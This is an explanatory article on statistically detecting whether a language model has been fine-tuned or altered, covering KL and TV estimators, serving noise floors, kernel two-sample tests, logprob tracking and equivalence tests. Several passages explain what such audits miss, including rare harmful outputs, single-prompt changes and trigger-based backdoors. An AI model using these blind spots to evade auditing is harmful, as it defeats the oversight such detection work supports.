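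Their own solution is a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. It also starts by sampling responses from the fine-tuned model. At each position, it uses the full logits to compute the exact next-token KL for that prefix, rather than using only the token that was sampled next. It adds these values along each response, then averages over responses. By the chain rule, the result is unbiased. It can't be negative, because every term is a KL, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of the Monte Carlo estimator.

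In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt, from 0.07 to 0.05 with five, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. Five responses per prompt therefore gave the same standard deviation that had previously required ten. The extra computation is small, since the model has to calculate all the logits anyway.

The benefit can be much larger for a rare token. If the harmful token could be the first in a reply, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator would include its full contribution of 0.00105 nats even if the token were never sampled. The prefixes are still sampled, so if the models differ only after an unusual opening, none of these estimators can detect the difference unless the sample includes that opening.

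Like the chain rule, all of these estimators need text generated by the first model in the KL. PyTorch's documentation for a ready-made version of k3, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, includes the same warning.

### Confidence intervals and repeated prompts

Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, as do the divergences measured on them, so the tokens and responses are not all separate pieces of evidence. A bootstrap clustered by prompt accounts for this. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, and recomputes the average divergence. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

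Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) studied rounding error in *The Illusion of Equivalence* by running 700 mathematics problems with five random seeds each. They bootstrapped all 3,500 runs as if they were independent. For Llama 2 7B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, they report a mean KL of 10.68 and an interval from 10.63 to 10.74. Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so the five runs of each problem should be identical. If they are, there are only 700 independent observations, and the interval should be √5 times as wide, or about 10.56 to 10.80.

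With P prompts and M responses to each, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts) / P + (variance within prompts) / (P × M)

Extra responses per prompt shrink only the second term, so more prompts are usually a better use of the same budget. Amini and colleagues used the same 512 prompts throughout, so their standard deviations reflect only the second term.

Even a clustered bootstrap can't account for prompts missing from the evaluation set. If fine-tuning changes the answer to one prompt in 10,000, a set of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of the affected ones, and the interval will then be narrow and wrong.

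### Counting tokens when only text is available

Without log-probabilities, the simplest way to estimate TV is to sample the next token from each model many times and put the observed frequencies into the formula. This makes identical models look different, because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly and TV counts every mismatch as a difference.

The size of the error is easy to work out for a model that chooses evenly among K tokens. Suppose we draw n tokens, then another n from the same model. Each token's frequency has a variance of about 1/(Kn), so the difference between its two frequencies has a variance of about 2/(Kn). If that difference follows a bell curve, its average absolute size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which comes to 2/√(πKn). Adding this up over K tokens and halving the total, as TV requires, gives

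apparent TV between identical models ≈ √( K / (πn) )

With K = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.18, almost as high as the true TV of 0.20 for the swapped synonyms. To bring it down to 0.01, we would need about 3.2 million draws from each model.

JS has the same problem, with an upward bias of about K/(4n) nats, or 0.025 here, which is larger than the true value of 0.020 for the synonyms. KL is worse because it becomes infinite if even one token appears in the first sample and not in the second. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, but then the estimate depends on the constant.

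Subtracting the apparent TV between identical models doesn't remove the bias from sampling error. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probabilities of half of the 1,000 tokens and lowered those of the other half, all by the same amount, for a true TV of 0.20. The TV computed from the counts would be about 0.25, and subtracting the 0.18 expected between identical models would leave 0.07, about a third of the true value. A permutation test, which reshuffles the samples between the two models, can show whether the observed difference exceeds chance, but it doesn't estimate the true TV.

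A better estimator doesn't reduce the required sample size much either. Price and colleagues cite a theorem that any method of estimating TV to within ε from samples over K outcomes needs on the order of K/(ε² ln K) draws, so the best method can reduce the number of draws that simple counting needs by little more than a factor of ln K.

The K in these formulas should not be confused with the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3 has a nominal vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and Qwen one of 151,643, but at most prefixes a handful of tokens share nearly all the probability. For unequal probabilities pᵢ, the same derivation gives

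apparent TV between identical models ≈ Σᵢ √( pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / √(πn)

The approximation holds for tokens that appear several times in the sample. If one token has a probability of 90% and ten others have 1% each, 10,000 draws give an apparent TV of only 0.007, however many unused tokens the vocabulary contains. The bias is therefore largest where the model has many plausible continuations, such as at the start of a story.

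Counting fails for whole responses. Two samples of 500-token stories will almost certainly have no story in common, even if the same model wrote both, so the estimated TV is 1.

### What a short list of log-probabilities can show

When an interface lists only the most likely tokens, analysts commonly either merge all the unlisted tokens into a single bin that holds the remaining probability, or drop them and rescale the listed probabilities to sum to 1.

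The leftover bin gives a lower bound on the true divergence because, by the data-processing inequality, merging tokens cannot increase KL, JS or TV. *LESS Is More* (Mohamed, Shang and Vazirgiannis, 2026) uses a leftover bin to compute JS between successive steps of a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. The method keeps every token that is among the likeliest at either step and merges the rest.

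They could do this because they had the complete distributions. With two separate lists from a commercial interface, a token on the fine-tuned model's list may be missing from the base model's. Its base probability is then unknown, so the simplest valid approach is to keep only the tokens on both lists and merge everything else.

Rescaling can make a divergence too low or too high, so the result is not a bound on the true value. Suppose the two listed tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 and 0.3 in the fine-tuned model. After rescaling, both models have probabilities of two thirds and one third, so the TV is zero, although the true TV is at least 0.3. Now suppose the two listed tokens have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, and fine-tuning swaps them and changes nothing else. The true TV is 0.02, but rescaling raises the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which makes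 both the TV and the KL ten times too high. The leftover bin gives a TV of 0.3 in the first case and the true value of 0.02 in the second.

A lower bound can be far below the true value. Suppose the harmful token that rose from one in a billion to one in 10,000 is not on the list, and the unlisted tokens had a total probability of 1%. When merged, they rise from 1% to about 1.01%, which adds roughly 0.0000005 nats to KL(fine-tuned‖base), about 1/2,000 of the true figure.

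### Models with different tokenizers

Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but developers sometimes add a few tokens, such as markers for conversation turns. If the fine-tuned model can produce a token that isn't in the base model's vocabulary, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is infinite, while KL(base‖fine-tuned) stays finite. TV and JS also stay finite and rise with the probability of the new tokens. Top-k overlap falls only if a new token reaches the top k.

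Comparing models with unrelated tokenizers is a bigger problem. One model may write "unhelpful" as a single token and the other as "un" followed by "helpful". Even if both are certain to write the word, a token-by-token comparison shows no agreement, with a TV of 1, a JS of ln 2, an infinite KL and a top-1 overlap of zero. Dropping the tokens that the vocabularies don't share and rescaling the remaining probabilities is as unreliable as rescaling a top-k list.

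Comparing the models on whole strings is safer. The same response can be tokenized separately for each model and its token log-probabilities summed, and the difference between the two totals can go into a response-level estimate of KL. Any average should then be per character or per byte, since the number of tokens differs between the models. The result is still approximate, because a string's exact probability is a sum over every possible tokenization and researchers usually score only the standard one. Wasserstein distances and two-sample tests that work on text avoid the issue because they don't use tokens.

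### The cost of estimating total variation

The lack of a chain rule for TV does not prevent anyone from estimating it for whole responses. Price and colleagues use the identity

response-level TV = average, over responses y written by the fine-tuned model, of max( 0, 1 − B(y)/F(y) )

With full logits, a researcher can compute B(y)/F(y) exactly for any response by adding up the token log-ratios. Each response contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the TV estimate, so extreme values can't dominate the average. About 600 responses are enough to estimate TV to within 0.05 with 90% confidence, whatever their length.

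Estimation takes more work when access to the models is weaker. In the next table, L is the length of a response in tokens, ε is the permitted error, K is the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix, and σ is the noise in the probabilities as a fraction of their size. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Access to both models | Queries that are enough | Queries that any method needs |
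|---|---|---|
| Exact logits after any prefix | L/ε² | L/ε² |
| Noisy logits after any prefix | (L + L²σ²)/ε² | (L + Lσ²)/ε² |
| Sampled next tokens after any prefix | L²K/ε² | LK/ε² |

The best earlier method for sampled tokens needed L³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the nominal vocabulary. Replacing m with K matters a lot for a model like Qwen, whose developers recommend sampling from the top 20 tokens. Repeated queries don't always return the same top 20, but Price and colleagues found that the combined set was only 3–10% larger than the nominal k.

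For responses of L = 500 tokens with K = 20, the sufficient number of queries is 10,000 times higher with sampled tokens than with exact logits. In a simulation with a known true TV, the gap was about 600-fold at an error of 0.05. Noise in the logits increases the number of queries much less. At σ = 1.9%, the highest noise level reported when rescoring text on a real server, L²σ² is about 90, which adds less than a fifth to L.

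The table's last row assumes that the researcher can choose any prefix and ask for the next token, which an interface that returns only complete replies does not allow. With such an interface, even deciding whether two distributions over strings of L two-valued tokens are identical takes on the order of 2^(L/2) samples in the worst case.

Price and colleagues argue that TV should be used more, partly because trivial differences can make KL infinite, such as serving one copy of a model with top-20 truncation and another with top-30, or blocking swear words in only one copy. No finite sample can guarantee an estimate of KL to a fixed precision, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could make KL arbitrarily large. TV avoids both problems and limits how much any score on a 0-to-1 scale can differ between the models.

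The main argument for KL is the chain rule, which also lets researchers see which positions a difference comes from. KL's sensitivity to unlikely outcomes is another reason to keep it when looking for rare harmful behaviour, even though it is occasionally infinite.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does a vast number of additions for each token.

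Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions varies. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how many people are using the server, so their requests can change the result of yours. The lab sent the same prompt about Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should always give the same answer, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

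When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on the same work, that SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, has since added.

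Price and colleagues measured the combined effect of such differences by running the same Qwen3-0.6B weights on SGLang and on vLLM, another open-source serving program. Each program generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint, at temperature 1 with top-20 truncation. The response-level TV between the two programs was 0.586, so an ideal guesser shown one response could identify which program generated it 79% of the time.

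Half of that TV, 0.29, came from responses containing a token that one program had in its top 20 and the other did not. KL is infinite on those responses. The rest came from slight differences in probability that accumulated over 500 tokens.

The figure depended heavily on the conditions:

| What varied | TV between vLLM and SGLang |
|---|---|
| Top-k truncation at 5, 20 and 100 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.45 |
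| Six different prompts | 0.37 (code) to 0.59 (the story) |
| Same responses rescored in batches of 256 and 1,024 | 0.363, 0.423 |

The responses used for the last row came from the original runs, so its figures are not strictly TVs between two programs running at those batch sizes. But they show that a setting most users never see can matter as much as the prompt. The figure for code seems to be lower because the model was more confident there. The tokens it chose had an average probability of 0.70 in code and 0.54 in the story, and the two programs' probabilities differed less when the model was nearly certain of a token.

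These TVs would make fine-tuning hard to detect, but the same disagreement looks small when measured as per-token KL. On the story prompt, where both programs kept the chosen token, the differences between their log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.051, or about 0.0013 nats per token by Schulman's k2 estimator. Thinking Machines Lab found a similar figure, around 0.001, between the software that generated text during reinforcement learning and the software that trained on it. Prasad and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma model differed from its base by 0.013 to 0.019 nats per token. These are different models on different text, but they suggest that a mismatch in serving software could account for a tenth of the KL measured for a typical fine-tune, and all of it when the fine-tuning effect is subtle.

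### Measuring the noise floor first

The noise floor is the divergence between a model and a second run of the same model. A researcher can measure it before comparing anything else:

1. Sample responses from the model that comes first in the KL, and save the exact tokens.
2. Score those tokens with the base model in two separate runs, using the serving program, batch sizes and truncation planned for the real comparison. The divergence between the runs is the noise floor.
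3. Score the same tokens with the fine-tuned model under the same conditions.
4. If the result is close to the floor, score everything several more times and average the probabilities.

Averaging repeated scores helps separate random noise from a lasting difference. Price and colleagues compared several implementations of attention, one of the main steps in a language model's computation. For one pair, the estimated TV fell with repeated scoring until it reached the noise floor, and the two implementations turned out to be running the same code. For another pair, it levelled off above the floor because the two implementations computed slightly different distributions.

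The scoring run should also follow the same steps as generation. vLLM and SGLang both have a function that scores a finished text in one pass, but it does not reproduce the probabilities used during generation. SGLang's function assigned a probability of zero to 37% of the responses SGLang had just generated. When Price and colleagues instead made each program generate the saved text again, forcing every token and recording its probability, no response had a probability of zero.

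Saving the tokens in the first step matters because two runs that write their own text soon stop being comparable. Chodavarapu and Xu compared models with and without a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them and should make no mathematical difference to the output. They used FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily, and let both versions write 128 tokens. All 31,500 pairs of texts differed, and the mean KL at each step was between 10.7 and 12.8 nats. Most of that can't be a noise floor in the sense used here. Once the texts differ, the two versions are predicting the next token after different prefixes, and even identical models would then give different predictions.

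In a shorter FP16 test of 32 steps, the KL was about 0.11 nats and about 1% of tokens changed. With the more precise FP32 format, the KL fell to around 0.000000025 and no tokens changed, which is good evidence that rounding starts the divergence. The two FP16 results are hard to reconcile, because if 1% of tokens change, roughly a quarter of the 128-token pairs should have stayed identical. None did, and more than half already differed at the first token. Even 0.11 nats is about 100 times the figure from Thinking Machines Lab. Neither number is a safe default for another setup, so each comparison needs its own noise floor.

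When only sampled text is available, the equivalent check is to draw two samples of the planned size from the base model and compute the divergence between them. This value can't simply be subtracted from the divergence measured between the base and fine-tuned models.

Noise also adds up along a response. At the 1.9% noise level mentioned above, two runs of the same model differ by about 0.0004 nats per token, or 0.18 nats over 500 tokens. The harmful token that rose from one in a billion to one in 10,000 adds only 0.00105 nats, which would be too little to detect in the total. But its log-probability rises by 11.5 at its own position, where typical noise is a few hundredths, so a researcher with full logits could find the change by comparing individual tokens.

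## Experiments that test whether a known change is detected

One way to judge a method for comparing models is to change a model deliberately and see whether the method detects the change. Most such experiments use two-sample tests, which check whether samples of output from the two models differ by more than chance would explain.

### How a two-sample test works

Suppose a researcher sends the same prompt five times to a base model and five times to its fine-tuned version. None of the base model's responses contains a table, but four of the fine-tuned model's do. The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same response probabilities and the difference is due to chance. To test it, the researcher needs a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the models differ. One option is the gap between the shares of responses with a table, which is 80 percentage points here.

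If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" carry no information, so shuffling them shouldn't matter. There are 252 ways to divide the ten responses into two groups of five. In 12 of them, all four tables fall in the same group, so the gap is as large as the one observed. The p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least that large, which is 12/252, or 0.048. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. This is called a permutation test, and for bigger samples, software typically tries about 1,000 random shuffles instead of all of them.

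The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. A test with a threshold of 0.05 will flag two identical models as different up to 5% of the time, so running it every hour could produce over 400 false alarms a year.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. If the base model never writes tables, the test in the example rejects only when at least four of the fine-tuned model's five responses contain one. The power is 74% if the fine-tuned model's true rate is 80%, but only 19% if the true rate is 50%, which is still a large change from 0%. More responses would raise the power in both cases.

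### How the kernel determines what a test can detect

Counting tables only works for a researcher who already suspects that tables have changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistic for comparing responses without naming a behaviour first. It requires a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of any two responses. For a single prompt,

MMD = (average similarity of two base responses) + (average similarity of two fine-tuned responses) − 2 × (average similarity of a base response and a fine-tuned response)

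MMD is zero if responses from different models are, on average, as similar as responses from the same model. Here, MMD is the squared distance between the models' average features, and the kernel determines the features. Some papers call the square root of this distance MMD instead.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, brought this approach to language models. They compared three kernels:

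- The exact-match kernel scores 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of consecutive tokens, of any length, that the two responses share.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which the two responses have the same token.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model answers a question about a wild mushroom with two tokens, a verdict followed by advice. The base model writes "edible, eat" half the time and "poisonous, avoid" the other half. After fine-tuning, it writes "edible, avoid" half the time and "poisonous, eat" the other half. In a second, harmless change, a model that always wrote "cook it first" now always writes "please cook it first". The table gives the MMD for each change as a percentage of its value when the two models' responses have nothing in common.

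| Kernel | Mushroom advice reversed | "Please" added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match | 100% | 100% |
| All-substrings | 33% | 25% |
| Hamming | 0% | 100% |

The Hamming kernel does not detect the dangerous change at all. Its features are the frequencies of each token at each position, which are the same in both models. Both start with "edible" half the time and end with "eat" half the time, and only the pairing of first and last words has changed. But adding "please" shifts every later token by one position, so no position matches any more.

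The exact-match and all-substrings kernels can detect any difference between two models, given enough samples. But the exact-match kernel can need more samples than it is possible to collect. Long responses almost never repeat, so in a sample of ordinary size the three averages that make up the MMD are all zero, and so is the MMD.

### Detecting changes from text

Gao and colleagues tested the kernels by asking models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared full-precision models with altered versions of them. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own model's text. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%.

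The Hamming test outperformed the tests that used the other two kernels. It also outperformed two standard tests, L1 and chi-squared, which count how often each complete response appears in each sample. L1 adds up the absolute differences between the two counts, while chi-squared squares the differences and scales them by the total count. If every response is unique, the L1 statistic is always 2 and this version of the chi-squared statistic is always 0, whether or not the models differ. The power of both tests fell sharply as Gao and colleagues lengthened the responses from 5 tokens to 50.

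A kernel based on edit distance, which would treat an added "please" as a small change, had only 15% power against 4-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. The edit-distance kernel shrinks exponentially with the number of edits, so it is practically zero for most pairs of 50-token responses, which is much the same problem the exact-match kernel has.

The median hides large differences between models. These are some of the Hamming test's results with 10 responses per prompt:

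| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test rejected unaltered copies of these models 5–6% of the time, so it was no better than chance at detecting 8-bit weights in Gemma. It was also weak at distinguishing full precision from the 16-bit format FP16, and its power rose slowly with more samples, while the other tests eventually reached full power on that comparison. Gao and colleagues suggest that FP16 changes the output in ways the Hamming kernel captures poorly, so the kernel's weakness seems to matter in practice as well as in the contrived mushroom examples.

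In the fine-tuning experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on either 1,000 additional Wikipedia passages or 1,000 coding examples, and both versions were tested on the Wikipedia task. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the Hamming test had more than 50% power in both cases. Power rose sooner for the model trained on Wikipedia text, but training on code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A tester can therefore use a two-sample test without guessing what the fine-tuning was about, but a rejection on Wikipedia text doesn't show that the fine-tuning involved Wikipedia.

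Finally, they used the test on 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. To be fair to providers that used FP16, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the FP16 versions of Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. One provider, Perplexity, failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its responses were also less varied than they should have been, which could be due to a different decoding setting rather than different weights.

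Counting tests work much better when a question has only a few possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a short list. Models have characteristic preferences even when they are supposed to choose at random. For each of five questions, Miao and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare 50 answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. They tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and substituted each model for every other. For the four models they examined in detail, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of one of these models cost between 0.3 and 5 cents.

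Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values so that one strong result can decide the outcome. If one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005. Averaging across questions would have weakened the evidence from the one that revealed the difference. Replacing a whole model is a much bigger change than most fine-tuning, so these success rates don't apply to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

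### Detecting changes from log-probabilities

The test that Chauvin and colleagues built on the single letter "x" is also a permutation test. Its statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ | average log-probability of token i in the first set − average log-probability of token i in the second set |

where the sum runs over the n tokens that appear in any of the returned lists. If a token is missing from one list, Chauvin and colleagues fill in the lowest log-probability on that list. They call the method logprob tracking. Each reply supplies up to 20 precise numbers instead of one randomly chosen token, which is why so little output is enough.

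To measure its sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model, some of them barely different from the original. The alterations are fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, setting some weights to zero, and adding random noise to the weights. The fine-tuning examples are real conversations with GPT-4. These resemble what chat models already produce, so the effect of fine-tuning on them should be hard to detect. They applied TinyChange to five models, producing 290 altered versions.

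They compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' Hamming test and with a benchmark test that checks whether a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions has changed. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that a comparison between an original and an altered model gives a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

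| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD with Hamming kernel | 0.670 | $146 |

The evidence that logprob tracking is cheaper than benchmark accuracy is very strong, but the evidence that it is more accurate is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two methods (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for benchmark accuracy) overlap a lot.

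The Hamming test's poor result depends partly on how the experimenters ran it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) also ran it at temperature 0 in a follow-up on nine models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, and it reached an AUC of 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. Their new method, which uses only text, reached 0.90 for $2.20 a year. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, so a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. With well-chosen prompts, a tester can therefore detect very small changes without log-probabilities.

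All three tests in the original comparison had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In the smallest Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as one ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, so it captures only part of the full update. They also used the same learning rate for both methods. Developers often use a much higher rate for LoRA, so LoRA changes in real models may be easier to detect than these results suggest.

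### What an alarm does and doesn't tell us

It is tempting to go from "the test detected a change" to "the change matters". The experiments give several reasons not to.

The Hamming test can reject when the weights haven't changed. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept five models fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the user's message. A system prompt of a single space made the test reject for three of the five models. Across this prompt and two others, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, the test rejected in 10 of 15 cases. Miao and colleagues' multiple-choice test has the same weakness. When a model's settings were overridden, the test rejected for some models even though the model was the right one.

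Even when the output has really changed, the size of the change is a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on coding problems, and found that the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs had a high MMD and similar accuracy because both endpoints failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

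Alarms on live endpoints have equally varied causes. Logprob tracking flagged 37 changes. In one of them, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. In the follow-up study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Neither test's output would have shown a user which kind of change had happened.

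In the extreme case, where the prompt is just the letter "x", fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation can change the log-probabilities of the first token after it, and so can fine-tuning that teaches a model to help with weapons. An alarm is evidence of harm only if harmful changes trigger it more often than harmless ones. If almost any fine-tuning triggers it, an alarm should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

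A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version already knows that the weights differ, so the null hypothesis is known to be false. Rejecting it adds no information, and a sufficiently general test will always reject it given enough samples. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) makes the same point about statistical models in general, since no model matches reality exactly.

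A test can be more informative if it compares more informative features. Wang and colleagues replaced the Hamming kernel with one that compares which tool a model picks from several that do the same job, such as three different calendar services. That test rejected in only 1 of the 15 system-prompt cases but still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It would be little use for finding a model that had started giving dangerous medical advice in plain text, because the model's choice of calendar service might not change.

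*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) separately tests features that people can read, such as a text's sentiment and the variety of its vocabulary, so a rejection at least shows which feature has shifted. But testing many features makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent features and a threshold of 0.05 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *You've Changed* therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests but makes each test less powerful.

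Sensitive alarms are still useful for deciding when to look more closely, as Chauvin and colleagues propose. Suppose a regulator has spent weeks evaluating a model served to the public through an endpoint. The evaluation applies only while the endpoint serves the same model, and repeating it every day would be impractical. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring flagged about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a regulator who re-evaluated the model after each alarm would do so about once a year. To keep false alarms rare, the researchers flagged a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum.

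This reply works for someone who expects a model to stay the same. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model needs a different kind of test, because a test that is certain to detect a change doesn't help them decide where to look.

### Why passing a test is not evidence of safety

If a test fails to reject, the models may be the same, or the test may lack the power to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues' standard test uses 25 prompts with 10 responses each, or 250 responses per model. If fine-tuning has made one response in 1,000 harmful, there is a 78% chance that none of the 250 is harmful, in which case no analysis of the text can find one. If one harmful response is sampled, it will barely affect an average over all the pairs. A behaviour confined to one prompt in 10,000 is even less likely to be found with 25 prompts.

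Logprob tracking may still set off an alarm in both cases, but it uses only the first token. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a change that doesn't affect that token, such as one that shortens responses.

### Allowing for a tolerated amount of change

A standard test checks whether two models are exactly the same, but testers rarely need to know that. They can change the question in two ways. Let D be the distance between the models, measured by MMD, TV or another measure, and let ε be the largest distance the tester will accept.

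| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | D = 0 | The models differ |
| Tolerant | D ≤ ε | The models differ by more than ε |
| Equivalence | D ≥ ε | The models differ by less than ε |

A tolerant test suits an alarm that should ignore small changes, but passing it is not evidence that the models are close, because the test may have lacked power. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the models are too far apart, so a sample that is too small leads to "not shown to be equivalent" instead of false reassurance. Medical researchers use equivalence tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an expensive one.

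Liu and Gandy construct equivalence tests for MMD. In the more cautious version, the tester estimates sampling error with a bootstrap and declares two distributions equivalent only if the measured MMD is below ε by more than that error could explain. A version based on a normal approximation has more power, but when ε is small it can lead the tester to wrongly declare equivalence too often.

A test that tolerates small differences needs many more samples than one that checks for an exact match. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies tests that compare samples with a known distribution over n outcomes, using TV as the distance. Testing for an exact match takes on the order of √n samples. If the test must accept distances up to half the size of those it must detect, it takes on the order of n/log n. For a million outcomes, ignoring constant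 factors, that is an increase from 1,000 samples to about 72,000.

The test's user must also choose the tolerance, ε. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, did this by measuring changes whose importance they already understood. They compared toxicity scores for the responses of Llama 3 8B Instruct and five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. Their lowest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. Their highest, 0.076, was the distance between the original and a version trained to refuse less. At the low end of this range, the test flagged all five fine-tuned versions every time. As the tolerance rose towards each version's true distance from the original, the detection rate fell, and beyond that distance it was close to zero. For translation quality,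 they instead set the tolerance to the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

The choice of D matters at least as much as the choice of ε. With the Hamming kernel, the model that reversed its mushroom advice is at distance zero from the original, so the test would miss it even at the strictest tolerance. With TV and a tolerance of 0.01, a fine-tuned model could pass an equivalence test while giving a harmful response nearly once in 100 attempts, even if the base model never gave one. Richter and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring distance on scores for one specific behaviour, such as toxicity, so that changes in wording don't count. They recommend their test as a quick screen before a full evaluation, and warn that it is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

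## Token-by-token measurements on real fine-tuned models

A two-sample test gives one result for a whole model. Someone with access to both models' logits can also compare the models at every token of a response to see where they differ. *Sparse but Critical*, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, does this with Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. One version was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets updates raise a token's probability more freely than they lower it. The other, SimpleRL, was trained under tighter limits.

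### Most positions barely change

Each fine-tuned model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. The team computed JS between the base and fine-tuned next-token distributions at each position. They chose JS over KL partly because memory limits often make it impractical to store full distributions, and JS stays finite even when the tokens kept from each distribution differ.

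JS was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Truncation accounts for only some of this. The team compared the distributions after top-p truncation at 0.7, the setting they used to generate the text. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%, only that token remains in each distribution, and JS is exactly zero even if one model gave it 71% and the other 99%. The changes were still sparse when the team used estimates of the full distributions on AIME 2025.

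An average would hide this pattern, because a JS of 0.01 at 10% of positions has the same mean as a JS of 0.1 at 1% of positions. The team saw a difference of this kind when they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with two DAPO settings. The stricter setting changed fewer positions, but it changed the most affected ones more. They also found that the 95th and 99th percentiles of JS grew faster than the lower ones across checkpoints in one run.

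Which tokens fine-tuning changed depends on context. Numerals and operators mostly appeared where JS was low, and function words and reasoning terms often appeared where it was high. However, "the" was one of the most common tokens at high-JS positions even though JS was low at the great majority of its occurrences.

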